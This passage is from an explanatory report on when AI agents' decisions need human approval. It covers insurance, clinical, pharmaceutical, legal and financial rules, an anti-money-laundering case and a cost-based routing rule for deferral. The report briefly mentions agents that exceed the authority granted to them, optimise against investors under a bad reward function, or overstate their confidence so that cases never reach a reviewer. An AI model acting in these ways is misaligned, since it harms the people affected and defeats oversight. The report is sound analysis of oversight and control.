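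### A federal bill on private insurance

In Congress, H.R. 10210, the Doctors Not AI Act, would extend the reservation to private health insurance nationwide. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced it on 1 September 2026. According to *Landsman Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Keep AI from Making Health Care Decisions* (Office of Rep. Greg Landsman, 2026), the bill would let insurers use AI to help process claims, but only a licensed professional with appropriate expertise could deny a claim based on medical necessity, and only after independently reviewing the patient's circumstances.

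Insurers would also have to put the AI system's outputs in the administrative record and make the documentation available to patients, according to *Barrett Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Protect Patients From AI Insurance Denials* (Office of Rep. Tom Barrett, 2026). This could be the most useful part of the bill for an appeal, because a patient who can see the agent's summary can compare it with her hospital record and notice what is missing.

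The bill has not advanced far. The House referred it to three committees on the day it was introduced (FastDemocracy, *HR 10210*, 2026), and on 8 October 2026 Skeete's *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026* still listed its status as introduced.

The bill's main legal effect would be on employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, because federal benefits law keeps most state insurance rules, including SB 1120, from applying to those employers' plans. It would probably not help the woman with the stroke, because Medicare comes under a different statute. According to its long title, the bill amends the statutes on group health plans and on group and individual insurance. A separate bill, H.R. 9734, deals with AI in Medicare Advantage denials.

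### Clinical care under California's AB 1979

The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that only a natural person with a licence may practise medicine in California, so an AI system may not diagnose or treat a patient. A physician may use AI as a tool but must meet the standard of care, meaning the skill and care that reasonably careful physicians would use in similar circumstances.

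These duties fall on the physician, who often doesn't choose the software or set the number of patients per hour. The governor signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026, and from 1 January 2027 it adds a duty for the organisation. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever AI output informs a patient's care. They may not use AI to independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves to a licensed person, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. The law exempts work that needs no professional judgment, such as sending reminders, and does not cover health insurers.

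The legislature started with something much stricter.

- The March 2026 version prohibited practices from using AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgment, according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026).
- The April version, which an earlier edition of the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) summarises, allowed such uses. But it required practices to ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on a system's output, and that a professional exercised independent judgment when reviewing and approving a decision based on it.
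- The July version dropped the ban on decisions based solely on AI output. It replaced the duty to ensure that professionals exercise judgment with a duty to take reasonable steps so that they keep the ability to exercise it. The enacted law has the same wording on this point.

The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), which tracks these changes, calls them "moderately significant", which seems an understatement. The April version would have let a regulator ask whether a doctor had used her judgment on a given patient, but under the enacted version the question is whether she was able to use it.

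Hospitals, insurers and technology companies had lobbied against the stricter drafts. In *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, Farouk argued on behalf of the California Hospital Association that the bill failed to distinguish AI that informs clinical decisions from AI that replaces them. This is a fair criticism of the March version, which, read literally, would have banned software that warns a nurse about a deteriorating patient. The association's *Bill Tracker* lists its final position as neutral. Lawyers' summaries may now mislead clinics about the result. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes AB 1979 as requiring reasonable steps to ensure that a provider "exercises" independent judgment, which is close to the wording the legislature removed.

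#### Approving recommendations in batches

The difference between being able to exercise judgment and actually exercising it matters most when a doctor approves many recommendations at once. Suppose an agent at a clinic reads the overnight laboratory results and recommends dose changes for 40 patients. A doctor reads the first three recommendations, then approves all 40 with one click.

AB 1979 doesn't mention batch approval. The clinic could argue that it complied because the physician was free to open and reject any entry, and that the agent did not act independently because nothing happened until she pressed the button. A regulator could answer that approving 40 patients in two minutes leaves no real ability to judge, that reasonable steps would include allowing enough time or removing the button, and that the agent had in effect prescribed for the 37 patients whose entries the physician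 never read. Both arguments fit the text. The law doesn't define "reasonable steps", so the licensing boards or the courts will have to decide.

The physician has a weaker legal position than the clinic. California law already requires an appropriate examination and a medical reason before a doctor prescribes, and the standard of care applies to each patient separately. She could face discipline for the 37 prescriptions, while her employer, which bought the agent and filled her morning with appointments, could argue that it took reasonable steps.

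The enforcement provisions follow the same pattern. They put violations by physicians under the state's medical boards and let a licensing board seek an injunction if a violation amounts to unlicensed practice. They preserve other legal remedies but set no specific penalty for a hospital. A doctor's ability to disagree with an AI system is also less useful if her employer can punish her for disagreeing. The governor also vetoed a companion bill, AB 2575, which according to Holland & Knight would have protected workers from retaliation for declining to rely on an AI system.

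### Releasing medicines in the EU

A drug maker in the EU can't put a batch of medicine on the market until a Qualified Person has certified it. A batch is the quantity made in one production run, which can be many thousands of packs. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on human medicines, a Qualified Person needs a degree in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject, and normally at least two years of practical experience with an authorised manufacturer. The Qualified Person certifies in a register that the company made and checked the batch in line with the law and the product's marketing authorisation. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who fails in these duties.

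A company needs the Qualified Person's certificate to approve a batch of medicine but can hold one back without it. The insurance laws instead reserve refusals for a professional. Both sets of rules reserve the decision that could harm patients, which in insurance is refusing care and in manufacturing is releasing a contaminated medicine that patients cannot test.

Annex 16 of the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice allows the Qualified Person to rely on checks by trained colleagues, contractors and other Qualified Persons rather than repeat the laboratory tests, provided that the Qualified Person has continuing assurance that this reliance is well founded. This is perhaps the closest traditional equivalent to reviewing an agent's work, since one person signs for a long chain of steps that they mostly did not see. It works because the manufacturer has procedures for each step and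 has to record and investigate departures from them. A person reviewing the work of an agent that chooses its own search terms has much less to rely on.

The European Commission published a draft of another annex, Annex 22, on AI in manufacturing for consultation in July 2025, and the final wording may differ. For critical uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft allows only models that stay fixed once in use and always give the same output for the same input. It says manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models for these purposes. Most current agents are built on large language models, so under the draft a manufacturer could not let one decide whether tablets pass inspection. An agent that summarises production records for the Qualified Person is harder to classify, but its use is probably critical if she relies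 on the summary to certify the batch.

Under the draft, if a manufacturer tests a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision, it must describe the operator's responsibility, keep records of the review and monitor the operator's training and consistency, as it would for any other manual process. The operator may have to check every output, depending on the risk and on how well the manufacturer has tested the model. The draft also suggests that a model should mark a result as undecided when its confidence is low, which works as an approval trigger.

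None of the insurance or clinical laws described above requires an organisation to measure how well its reviewers perform. Under the draft, however, a manufacturer that relies on a reviewer to make up for limited testing must also monitor the reviewer. The draft doesn't set a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch, but a manufacturer would have trouble showing consistent performance without measuring something like it.

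Other decisions at a drug company do not require this kind of sign-off. EU law requires a company to have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of side effects, but that person oversees the system and does not approve each report. If an agent labels a serious side effect as minor, the label can stand even though no named professional has agreed to it.

### Legal work

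The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest association of US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets the ABA's model rules of professional conduct, which nearly every state has adopted in some form. It says that to meet their duty of competence, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the AI tool they use can and can't do, though they don't have to be experts in the technology. It also says they can't rely on the tool alone for tasks that call for professional judgment, such as advising a client or negotiating a claim.

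Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants to use a tool to summarise a large set of long contracts can test it on a smaller set by reading those contracts and comparing them with the summaries. If the summaries are accurate, she doesn't necessarily have to read the rest. The opinion is stricter about court filings. Before submitting anything, the lawyer must review the tool's output, including the legal analysis and citations, and correct any errors. A lawyer who let an agent file documents without this review would therefore be in breach, even if the documents were accurate.

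Under the opinion, the errors lawyers should correct include a failure to cite controlling authority, meaning a precedent that binds the court. Invented cases have attracted most of the attention, and courts have sanctioned lawyers for them, but a lawyer can find an invented case by looking up every citation in the draft. To find a precedent that the draft omits, she has to do her own research. The physician in the rehabilitation case has the same problem.

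The opinion applies the existing rules for supervising junior lawyers and non-lawyer assistants to the use of AI. Partners and other managers must set clear policies on its use, and supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to see that staff are trained and follow the rules. Both the opinion and AB 1979 place part of the duty on those who run the organisation, but only the opinion requires the lawyer to actually carry out the review before a filing goes to court.

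England and Wales have gone furthest in letting an AI system do the work of a law firm. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law. The firm uses AI to help small and medium-sized businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. It needed authorisation because the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves the conduct of litigation to authorised persons. The Act allows a firm to be an authorised person, whereas California law requires a doctor to be a human being.

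The SRA said it had sought assurance that the firm had processes for checking the quality of its work, protecting confidential information and avoiding conflicts of interest. It also described several limits on how the system operates:

- the system takes a step only if the client has approved it;
- it does not propose case law, which the SRA considered a high-risk area for large language models;
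- named solicitors are accountable for the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong;
- the firm carries the insurance that the SRA requires of law firms.

The client's approval is not expert review. A plumber chasing an unpaid bill of £3,000 can confirm the amount and the date of the job better than any solicitor, but he can't tell whether the claim uses the right legal argument. The expert safeguards are the quality checks and the solicitors' accountability, which, as the SRA described them, don't include a solicitor's signature on every letter. That may be reasonable for small debts, where paying a solicitor to read each letter could cost more than the client hopes to recover.

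Unlike the rules discussed so far, the limit on case law removes the task in which the system could invent precedents, so a reviewer doesn't have to catch them. This is practical only for work that doesn't require case law. Most claims for unpaid bills depend on a contract and an invoice, but a law firm couldn't handle an appeal without case law.

### When a decision needs a licensed person

These rules come from different professions and sometimes different decades, but they reserve decisions under similar conditions. The decision usually applies an open standard, such as medical necessity, to the facts of one case. A mistake harms someone outside the organisation who can't easily detect or undo it, while the organisation gains money or time from it. The rules assign the decision to a person who can lose a licence or an appointment over it.

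| Reserved decision | Open standard | Harm to an outsider | What the organisation gains from the mistake | Who answers professionally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denying care as medically unnecessary | Yes | Care lost or delayed | The cost of the care | Licensed clinician |
| Diagnosing or treating a patient | Yes | Injury or missed illness | Clinicians' time | Licensed clinician |
| Releasing a batch of medicine | Partly, since most checks have fixed limits | Unsafe medicine for many patients | The value of the batch | Qualified Person |
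| Filing a document with a court | Yes | A lost case or a misled judge | Lawyers' time | Lawyer, or in England and Wales the firm and its named solicitors |

The rehabilitation denial meets all these conditions. Specialists disagree about how to apply Medicare's requirements for a stay in a rehabilitation hospital. The patient loses days of therapy that she may not be able to make up, and the insurer saves the difference in cost between that hospital and a cheaper facility. Federal law therefore gives the decision to a licensed clinician.

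The agent's error, though, came earlier, when it searched the hospital record. Choosing which therapy notes are relevant takes clinical judgment, even though the search looks clerical. The patient can't see what the agent left out, and the insurer saves money when the missing note supports her. The search meets every condition except the last, because no rule discussed here reserves it for anyone in particular.

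CMS's requirement to decide on the patient's own history and clinical notes partly fills the gap, since a half-page summary is not a clinical note. An insurer could go further by adapting the Qualified Person's register. The physician would sign a statement that she had checked the therapy notes up to the day of the decision, which she couldn't truthfully do without opening the note from day five.

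## What financial supervisors ask of firms that use agents

Financial supervisors hold a firm responsible for what its systems do and let it decide where people must step in. Unlike the insurance and clinical laws, they rarely require a licensed person to make a particular decision. They have become more specific about agents since late 2025 and now expect firms to set the conditions under which an agent needs human approval. Most of what they have published is guidance, so a firm can choose different controls without breaking the law, but an examiner is likely to ask why.

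### FINRA's questions for brokerage firms

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, lists the risks it sees in agents:

- they may act without a person validating or approving what they do;
- they may go beyond the authority that the user gave them or meant to give them;
- their reasoning over many steps can be hard to trace;
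- they may store, disclose or misuse sensitive data;
- a general-purpose agent may not know enough about the industry;
- a badly designed reward function may lead an agent to optimise for something that harms investors.

Human approval is the obvious remedy for the first risk, but the third risk makes it less effective, because someone approving a trade can't check it properly if they can't trace how the agent arrived at it.

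FINRA's suggestions for controlling agents are mostly open questions. It advises firms to consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to put a "human in the loop", and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. For generative AI in general, it suggests storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version was in use, and having people check outputs regularly for errors. Recording the version matters because the errors reviewers found in one version may not be a good guide to the errors in the next.

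FINRA's binding rule here is Rule 3110, which requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business. FINRA connects the rule to generative AI in one case, where a firm uses the technology as part of its supervision, and says the firm's procedures may then consider the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. That passage doesn't mention agents. The rule also requires a registered principal, a supervisor who has passed a FINRA qualification exam, to review the firm's securities transactions and record the review in writing. It doesn't exempt transactions because an agent prepared them. However, the firm may use a risk-based system to choose which transactions the principal examines closely, so the principal doesn't have to approve every trade in advance.

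Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, has since described the agents that firms are starting to explore, including ones that execute trades and ones that monitor alerts for money laundering, both with "varying levels of human oversight". He adds that his observations create no new requirements, so a firm has to work out from Rule 3110 whether its trading agent needs a person's approval.

### The Financial Stability Board's draft

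The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its decisions aren't binding, but supervisors in many countries help write them and often draw on them later. Its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 10 June, offers financial firms a "menu" of 12 practices.

The practice on human oversight calls for people with the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Ability and authority also appear in the general laws on automated decisions. Incentive is a useful addition because an investigator whose bonus depends on how many cases she closes has a reason not to challenge an agent's recommendation to close them. The FSB suggests measuring and rewarding the quality of reviewers' decisions.

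The draft describes several forms of oversight that a firm can combine:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person approves every decision, which suits cases where accuracy matters more than speed.
- **AI-in-the-loop:** AI monitors performance and raises alerts, and people respond to them.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** a person intervenes periodically or when necessary, for instance when the system's confidence is low.
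- **Human-in-command:** people decide how much autonomy a system has and set its limits. The FSB intends this form for highly autonomous systems such as agents.
- **Kill switch:** a person can stop the system or restrict what it does.
- **Contestability:** the person affected can appeal.

The FSB's draft gives approving a health insurance claim as an example of a decision that might need a person every time. This is almost the reverse of the state insurance laws, which reserve denials to clinicians. The FSB may have chosen this example because its main concern is financial stability, and a wrongly paid claim is a loss to the firm. An insurer that followed it literally would have people check approvals while an agent issued denials, which would be illegal in much of the United States. The draft uses refusing a loan as an example of contestability, so the applicant would get an appeal but not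 necessarily a prior review.

For agents, the draft adds about a dozen possible measures. Firms can prohibit some actions and require human approval for others that are high-risk or outside the agent's original scope. They can require one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value, and keep agents away from payment systems so that a person has to execute each payment. They can also log the agent's intermediate steps and look for signs that it is using more data than its task needs.

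Another step is to study the reviewers. The FSB recommends investigating cases where people consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, and cases where they override them so often that it suggests a fault in the agent. Neither pattern is conclusive, but either can help a bank decide where to look for problems.

### What changed in the final version

The FSB published its final practices on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents, citing feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest and the distinct risks of the technology. The FSB now calls more intensive human oversight "critical" in higher-risk uses and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

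The June draft already included approval for high-risk actions and large transactions, but only as one item on a long list of steps that firms might take. A bank could have picked other steps, such as giving each agent an identifier and testing it before launch, and let the agent run without any approvals. That would be hard to reconcile with the final text.

The FSB also kept or expanded the limits on what agents may do. According to ABC Color's *El Consejo de Estabilidad Financiera insta a los bancos* (2026), banks will sometimes have to prohibit actions, such as those that exceed the bank's appetite for risk. They should train and deploy agents in secure environments, such as ones cut off from the network, or, where that isn't possible, limit agents' contact with systems, networks and other agents. Unlike an approval trigger, a prohibition still works when a tired reviewer misses something.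 But a completely isolated agent can't do much of the work that banks want agents for, so most banks will probably limit agents' contact instead.

The FSB's June draft suggested that, as agents spread through a firm, the firm should adapt its human resources controls and treat the agents as "synthetic employees". The FSB later dropped this idea altogether. The comparison is misleading about review, though it has some appeal because agents, like employees, should have the equivalent of a job description, a manager and access only to certain systems. A manager who signs off a junior colleague's work assumes that the colleague will mention a file she couldn't find and will stay as careful as she has been, and these assumptions may not hold for an agent. Ruppert had made a similar point about brokerage firms, that agents lack employees' tacit knowledge and may lack the transparency and predictability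 that ordinary supervision relies on.

The replacement text tells firms that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also quotes a warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if they gain new tools or receive new prompts. A bank therefore can't set its triggers once and leave them. If an agent could only read customer records when the bank wrote its list of triggers, and can now also send emails, the bank needs to review the list.

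### Supervisors in the UK and Asia

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has so far relied on its existing rules. It launched the Mills Review of AI in retail financial services in January 2026 and published it in July. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the rules that make senior managers personally responsible will not change, though the law firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI.

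The review sets out an "autonomy spectrum" of five roles. TLT, another law firm, describes the first three. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts with it. At the consultant stage, AI compares options and makes recommendations. In the later roles, people set boundaries, grant permissions and oversee outcomes. The names match a scheme that Feng, McDonald and Zhang published in 2025, whose last two roles are approver and observer. In that scheme, the agent consults the approver only when it gets stuck or meets a condition set in advance, and an observer can watch the agent or stop it.

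Manchanda and Lovegrove's *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework* presents the spectrum as a prediction of how firms will work by 2030, not as permission for firms to move along it. The physician with two buttons in the rehabilitation case would be close to an approver, but an insurer can't use the spectrum to determine whether that level of review is enough for a denial.

The review suggests that better models won't remove the need for control. Freshfields (2026) quotes its call for "human oversight as more is delegated", along with controls for reliability and explainability. On 19 October the FCA followed up with *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice from its supervisory work, contact with industry and testing programmes for firms. The examples help compliance officers see where their firms fall short of others, but they don't have the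 force of a rule.

The FCA's work on AI and cyber security describes controls that firms already use. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) lists human approval for higher-risk actions among them, along with limits on models' permissions and access to sensitive systems. Firms told the FCA that human oversight remained critical even as they automated more of this work. They have an obvious reason to say this to their supervisor, and the statement doesn't show how well the oversight works.

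In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover agents. Under these, a firm would assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it, then apply stronger controls where the risk is greater. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for all industries that is more concrete about agents. It recommends checkpoints for human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and when an agent behaves unusually. Irreversibility is a good trigger for approval because a firm can usually judge it in advance. Most people at a bank would agree that a sent payment or email is hard to take back, even if they disagree about which decisions are "high-risk".

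Hong Kong's securities regulator went further by naming specific uses. Its November 2024 circular classed investment recommendations, advice and research produced with language models as generally high-risk, and told firms to have a person check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client. Naming the uses gives firms less room to classify their most profitable ones as low-risk, but such a list becomes outdated quickly. The circular was written for models that produce text, and an agent that rebalances a client's portfolio can do harm without making a recommendation.

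### Model-risk guidance in the United States

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued detailed guidance for US banks on checking models. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number, defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. That definition is a rather poor fit for agents, though it fits credit scoring well.

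The guidance's central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, which is close to the FSB's list 15 years later. However, these people mainly challenged the model itself, before the bank used it and at intervals afterwards, and didn't approve its individual outputs.

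The federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider both new and quickly changing. US banks must still operate safely and soundly and comply with consumer and anti-money-laundering law, whatever software they use. But their examiners have no equivalent of SR 11-7 for agents, and the FSB's practices offer banks more guidance than their own supervisors do on when a person should approve an agent's action.

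### Can people review decisions one at a time?

A disagreement about whether human reviewers can keep up with agents underlies the guidance. If a bank's agent handles 20,000 alerts a month and recommends closing 19,000 of them, checking those closures at ten minutes each would take about 20 people working full time. If the bank employs only five, they have under three minutes per alert, and their approvals will soon provide very little evidence that the closures were right.

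One response is to supervise the system as a whole instead of approving individual decisions. Parts of the FSB's draft support this approach. The draft accepts that monitoring may sometimes have to be continuous or performed by AI, as long as firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the draft's recommendations as shaped by the limits of human review at scale. The Mills Review's spectrum, on which people move from doing tasks to setting boundaries, is consistent with this approach.

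There is a good case for it. Like sampling review, it can reveal errors that recur across cases. A firm that bears the cost of its agent's mistakes also has a reason to choose controls that work, rather than pay reviewers just to sign off.

But holding a firm accountable afterwards works only for mistakes that somebody discovers, and monitoring comes too late to stop a payment that has already left the country. An AI monitor can also miss what the agent missed. If it checks the denial in the rehabilitation case against the summary, it will find the two consistent, as the physician did. A general duty on the firm also does little to help a customer who has lost her account because of one wrong decision in 20,000.

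The argument about volume is strongest against approving every step an agent takes, and much weaker against approving a few kinds of final decision where the harm is large or hard to reverse. The FSB's final text supports approval for those decisions, and supervisors who prefer monitoring don't generally deny this. They and others still dispute which decisions should require approval, and firms have a financial interest in keeping that list short.

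### Closing a money-laundering alert

In a hypothetical case, monitoring software at a US bank raises an alert about a furniture importer that has made 11 cash deposits in three weeks, each between $9,000 and $9,900. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, and splitting up deposits to avoid those reports is a crime called structuring. The bank's AI agent finds two similar alerts from earlier years, which investigators closed because the importer takes a lot of cash during its sales. The agent recommends closing this alert too, without reporting the deposits to the authorities. It has not looked at an account that the owner's brother opened at another branch in the spring, which shows the same pattern of deposits.

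#### Who must decide

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, requires a bank to file a suspicious activity report on transactions of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve illegal funds or an attempt to evade reporting requirements, among other grounds. The brother's account is in the bank's own records, so the bank may have had reason to suspect structuring even though neither the agent nor any employee connected the two accounts.

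The regulation places the duty to report on the bank, but doesn't specify who must decide whether to file a report, or even that a human must. The bank has to appoint someone to coordinate its daily compliance with the money-laundering rules, but that officer needn't decide each case. The manual that federal bank examiners use says the bank should have a final decision-maker, either an individual or a committee, with the authority to decide whether to file. It describes the decision as inherently subjective and instructs examiners to focus on whether the bank has an effective process, and not to criticise a single failure to file unless it is significant or involves bad faith.

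Supervisors expect a designated person or committee to decide whether to report the importer, but the role requires no licence. This leaves a gap at the earlier stage, where banks close most alerts before a final decision-maker sees them, usually on a junior analyst's judgement. If the agent takes over the analyst's work, it can close an alert before the person described in the manual sees it. Brokerage firms have a similar reporting duty, so the surveillance agents that Ruppert mentions raise the same problem.

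The EU requires human involvement at a different point. Its 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, requires meaningful human intervention in automated decisions to refuse a customer or end the relationship. This would protect the importer if the bank's software decided to close its account, but the provision doesn't cover closing the alert, which is a favourable outcome for the importer.

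#### Which triggers would stop the agent

Most of the triggers in the supervisors' texts would let the recommendation through.

| Trigger | Does the agent stop? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction above a set value | No | Closing an alert moves no money |
| Step outside the agent's scope | No | The bank gave it the task of closing alerts |
| Low confidence | Probably not | Everything it read pointed the same way |
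| Use of more data than the task needs | No | It read too little |
| Irreversible action | Unclear | The bank can reopen an alert, but the money may be gone |
| High-risk action | Only if the bank has listed closures as high-risk | The FSB leaves the list to the firm |

Supervisors designed most of these triggers for agents that do too much, such as moving money or accessing other systems, but this agent did too little. To catch the error, the bank needs a trigger tied to the type of decision. It could require a person's approval before the agent closes any structuring alert involving more than $50,000, which would cover the importer's deposits of roughly $100,000. It could also require the agent to stop whenever the action log shows no search for linked accounts. Ordinary software can check the log, so the bank doesn't have to rely on the agent to detect its own omissions.

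The investigator who receives the case should work from the account records, and the file should show what she did herself. In its response to the FSB, JPMorgan Chase argued that firms should be able to distinguish an agent's actions from those of people and traditional software. Otherwise the bank's records might show only that an employee closed the alert, even if the agent did all the research and closing the alert was all she did.

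A bank may not have a record of why an alert was closed, because FinCEN and the banking agencies stated in October 2025 that banks aren't required to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. That was a reasonable way to save time when analysts were closing thousands of harmless alerts by hand. But if an agent closes them, the bank needs those records to check how well the agent is doing.

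Nobody outside the bank will supply that evidence. A customer who is laundering money won't appeal against a closed alert, and the victims of the underlying crime don't know the alert existed. For alerts below the $50,000 threshold, the bank therefore has to rely on sampling. Experienced investigators could reopen a random sample of 200 closed alerts a month and examine them from the original records. If 1% of the agent's closures are wrong, the sample will contain at least one wrong closure about 87% of the time, and two on average. Whether the bank should enlarge the sample or lower the threshold depends on what the extra reviews cost and how much harm a missed report does.

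## Calculating which decisions to send to a reviewer

A firm can choose which of an agent's decisions to review by comparing what a review is likely to save with what it costs. The calculation is simple, but firms have to guess some of the numbers, and some laws require review regardless of the result.

### The routing rule

The rule below covers prior approval and uses six quantities. The figures for the rehabilitation denial are invented.

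| Symbol | Meaning | Rehabilitation denial |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the agent's recommendation is wrong | 3% |
| d | Catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects | 60% |
| L | Loss from a wrong recommendation that nobody corrects | $5,000 |
| c | Cost of one review | $40 |
| f | Wrongful override rate, the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer changes for the worse | 2% |
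| M | Loss from one wrongful override | $500 |

A review saves L when the agent is wrong and the reviewer notices, which happens with probability p·d. The firm pays c every time. With probability (1 − p)·f, the agent was right and the reviewer spoils the decision, which loses M. Prior approval therefore pays when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·M

For the rehabilitation denial, the expected benefit is 0.03 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $90. The expected cost is $40 + 0.97 × 0.02 × $500 = $49.70, so the insurer should send the denial to a physician.

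The result depends heavily on the catch rate, which researchers can measure in experiments. If the catch rate is below about 33%, the review costs more than it saves. A physician who reads only the agent's summary will almost never catch a missing therapy note, so the insurer would lose money by paying $40 for that review to find this kind of error.

Review can be worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce the number of mistakes. Out of 1,000 recommended denials, 30 are wrong, and the physicians overturn 18 of those. They also overturn about 19 of the 970 correct denials, which leaves roughly 31 mistakes instead of 30. The reviews are still worthwhile because a wrong denial does ten times as much harm as a wrong approval.

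Review is harder to justify for approvals. Suppose the agent mistakenly approves a few sessions of outpatient therapy that the policy doesn't cover, at a loss of $300, and the other figures stay the same. The benefit of a review is then $5.40, while the cost is still $49.70. Even a perfect reviewer would raise the benefit only to $9. Reviewing these approvals would make sense only if the agent were wrong about 26% of the time or more, compared with about 1.7% for the denials. M may also be too low here, since overturning a correct approval means wrongly denying care.

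These sums include everyone's losses. The patient bears most of the $5,000 because she loses days of therapy, while the insurer pays the $40. A wrongful denial may save the insurer money, so an insurer that counted only its own losses could conclude it shouldn't review denials at all.

The 3% error rate is an average, and a firm does better if it can tell risky cases from safe ones. Suppose the agent's action log shows unopened therapy notes in 200 of the 1,000 denials, and 20 of those 200 denials are wrong. In the other 800, the agent opened every note, and 10 are wrong. Reviewing a denial with unopened notes saves $300 on average and costs $49. Reviewing one of the others saves $37.50 on average and costs almost $50. Reviewing only the 200 gives a net gain of $50,200, which is $9,900 more than reviewing all 1,000.

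### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The idea of handing over doubtful cases long predates AI agents. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) showed that a pattern recognition system that may decline to answer should do so whenever the probability that its best answer is correct falls below a threshold, which depends on the penalty for declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, so the system should answer only if it is more than 80% sure.

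In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same kind of threshold for language model agents. The agent should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error). If escalating costs $40 and an error costs $5,000, the threshold is 99.2%. The routing rule gives a lower threshold, about 98.3%, because it accounts for a physician who misses 40% of the errors and sometimes overturns a correct decision.

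*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody has exact probabilities in practice, and that firms usually don't know the costs either.

Chow's rule also doesn't account for what the person is good at. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is often wrong about tumours without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Their alternative, learning to defer, trains the model on the final result, whether the model or the doctor produced it. Chow's rule is the special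 case in which the person does equally well on every input.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) explains that if all errors are equally bad, the best policy is to defer to the person when they are more likely than the model to be right. A person who has information the model lacks can outperform even a very good model. The physician in the rehabilitation case, for example, could get such information by telephoning the ward.

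A firm that wants to use learning to defer needs evidence of how its reviewers perform. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) presents a method that learns from samples of an expert's decisions. To use it, an insurer would have to collect physicians' decisions on many similar requests, along with the right answers, which specialists may dispute.

The closest published match to the routing rule is in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), which studied a model that predicts on which days the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. In the paper's main scenario, missing a warm day costs 100 units, a false alarm costs 3 and an expert review costs 1. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction that the river is safe should go to review if its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a prediction of danger should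 go if that chance exceeds 33%. The thresholds differ because the two errors have different costs, which also explains the gap between denials and approvals in the insurance example.

Yu and colleagues then tested whether more elaborate routing works better. They built an estimator from six kinds of signal, including disagreement between models, and it ranked the model's errors slightly better than the model's confidence alone did. But routing by Chow's rule had a lower cost, at 0.416 units a day against 0.567. The estimator had to judge risks close to 1% after training on only 1,195 days of data, which is hard with so few errors to learn from. An insurer with a few dozen confirmed wrongful denials would have the same difficulty.

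### Confidence as a trigger

The routing rule needs a value of p for each case, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the agent how sure it is. This works only if the agent is well calibrated, meaning that it is right in about 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. At a threshold of 98.3%, a small overstatement is enough to prevent review. An agent that is right 97% of the time but always reports 99% confidence will never send a case to a physician.

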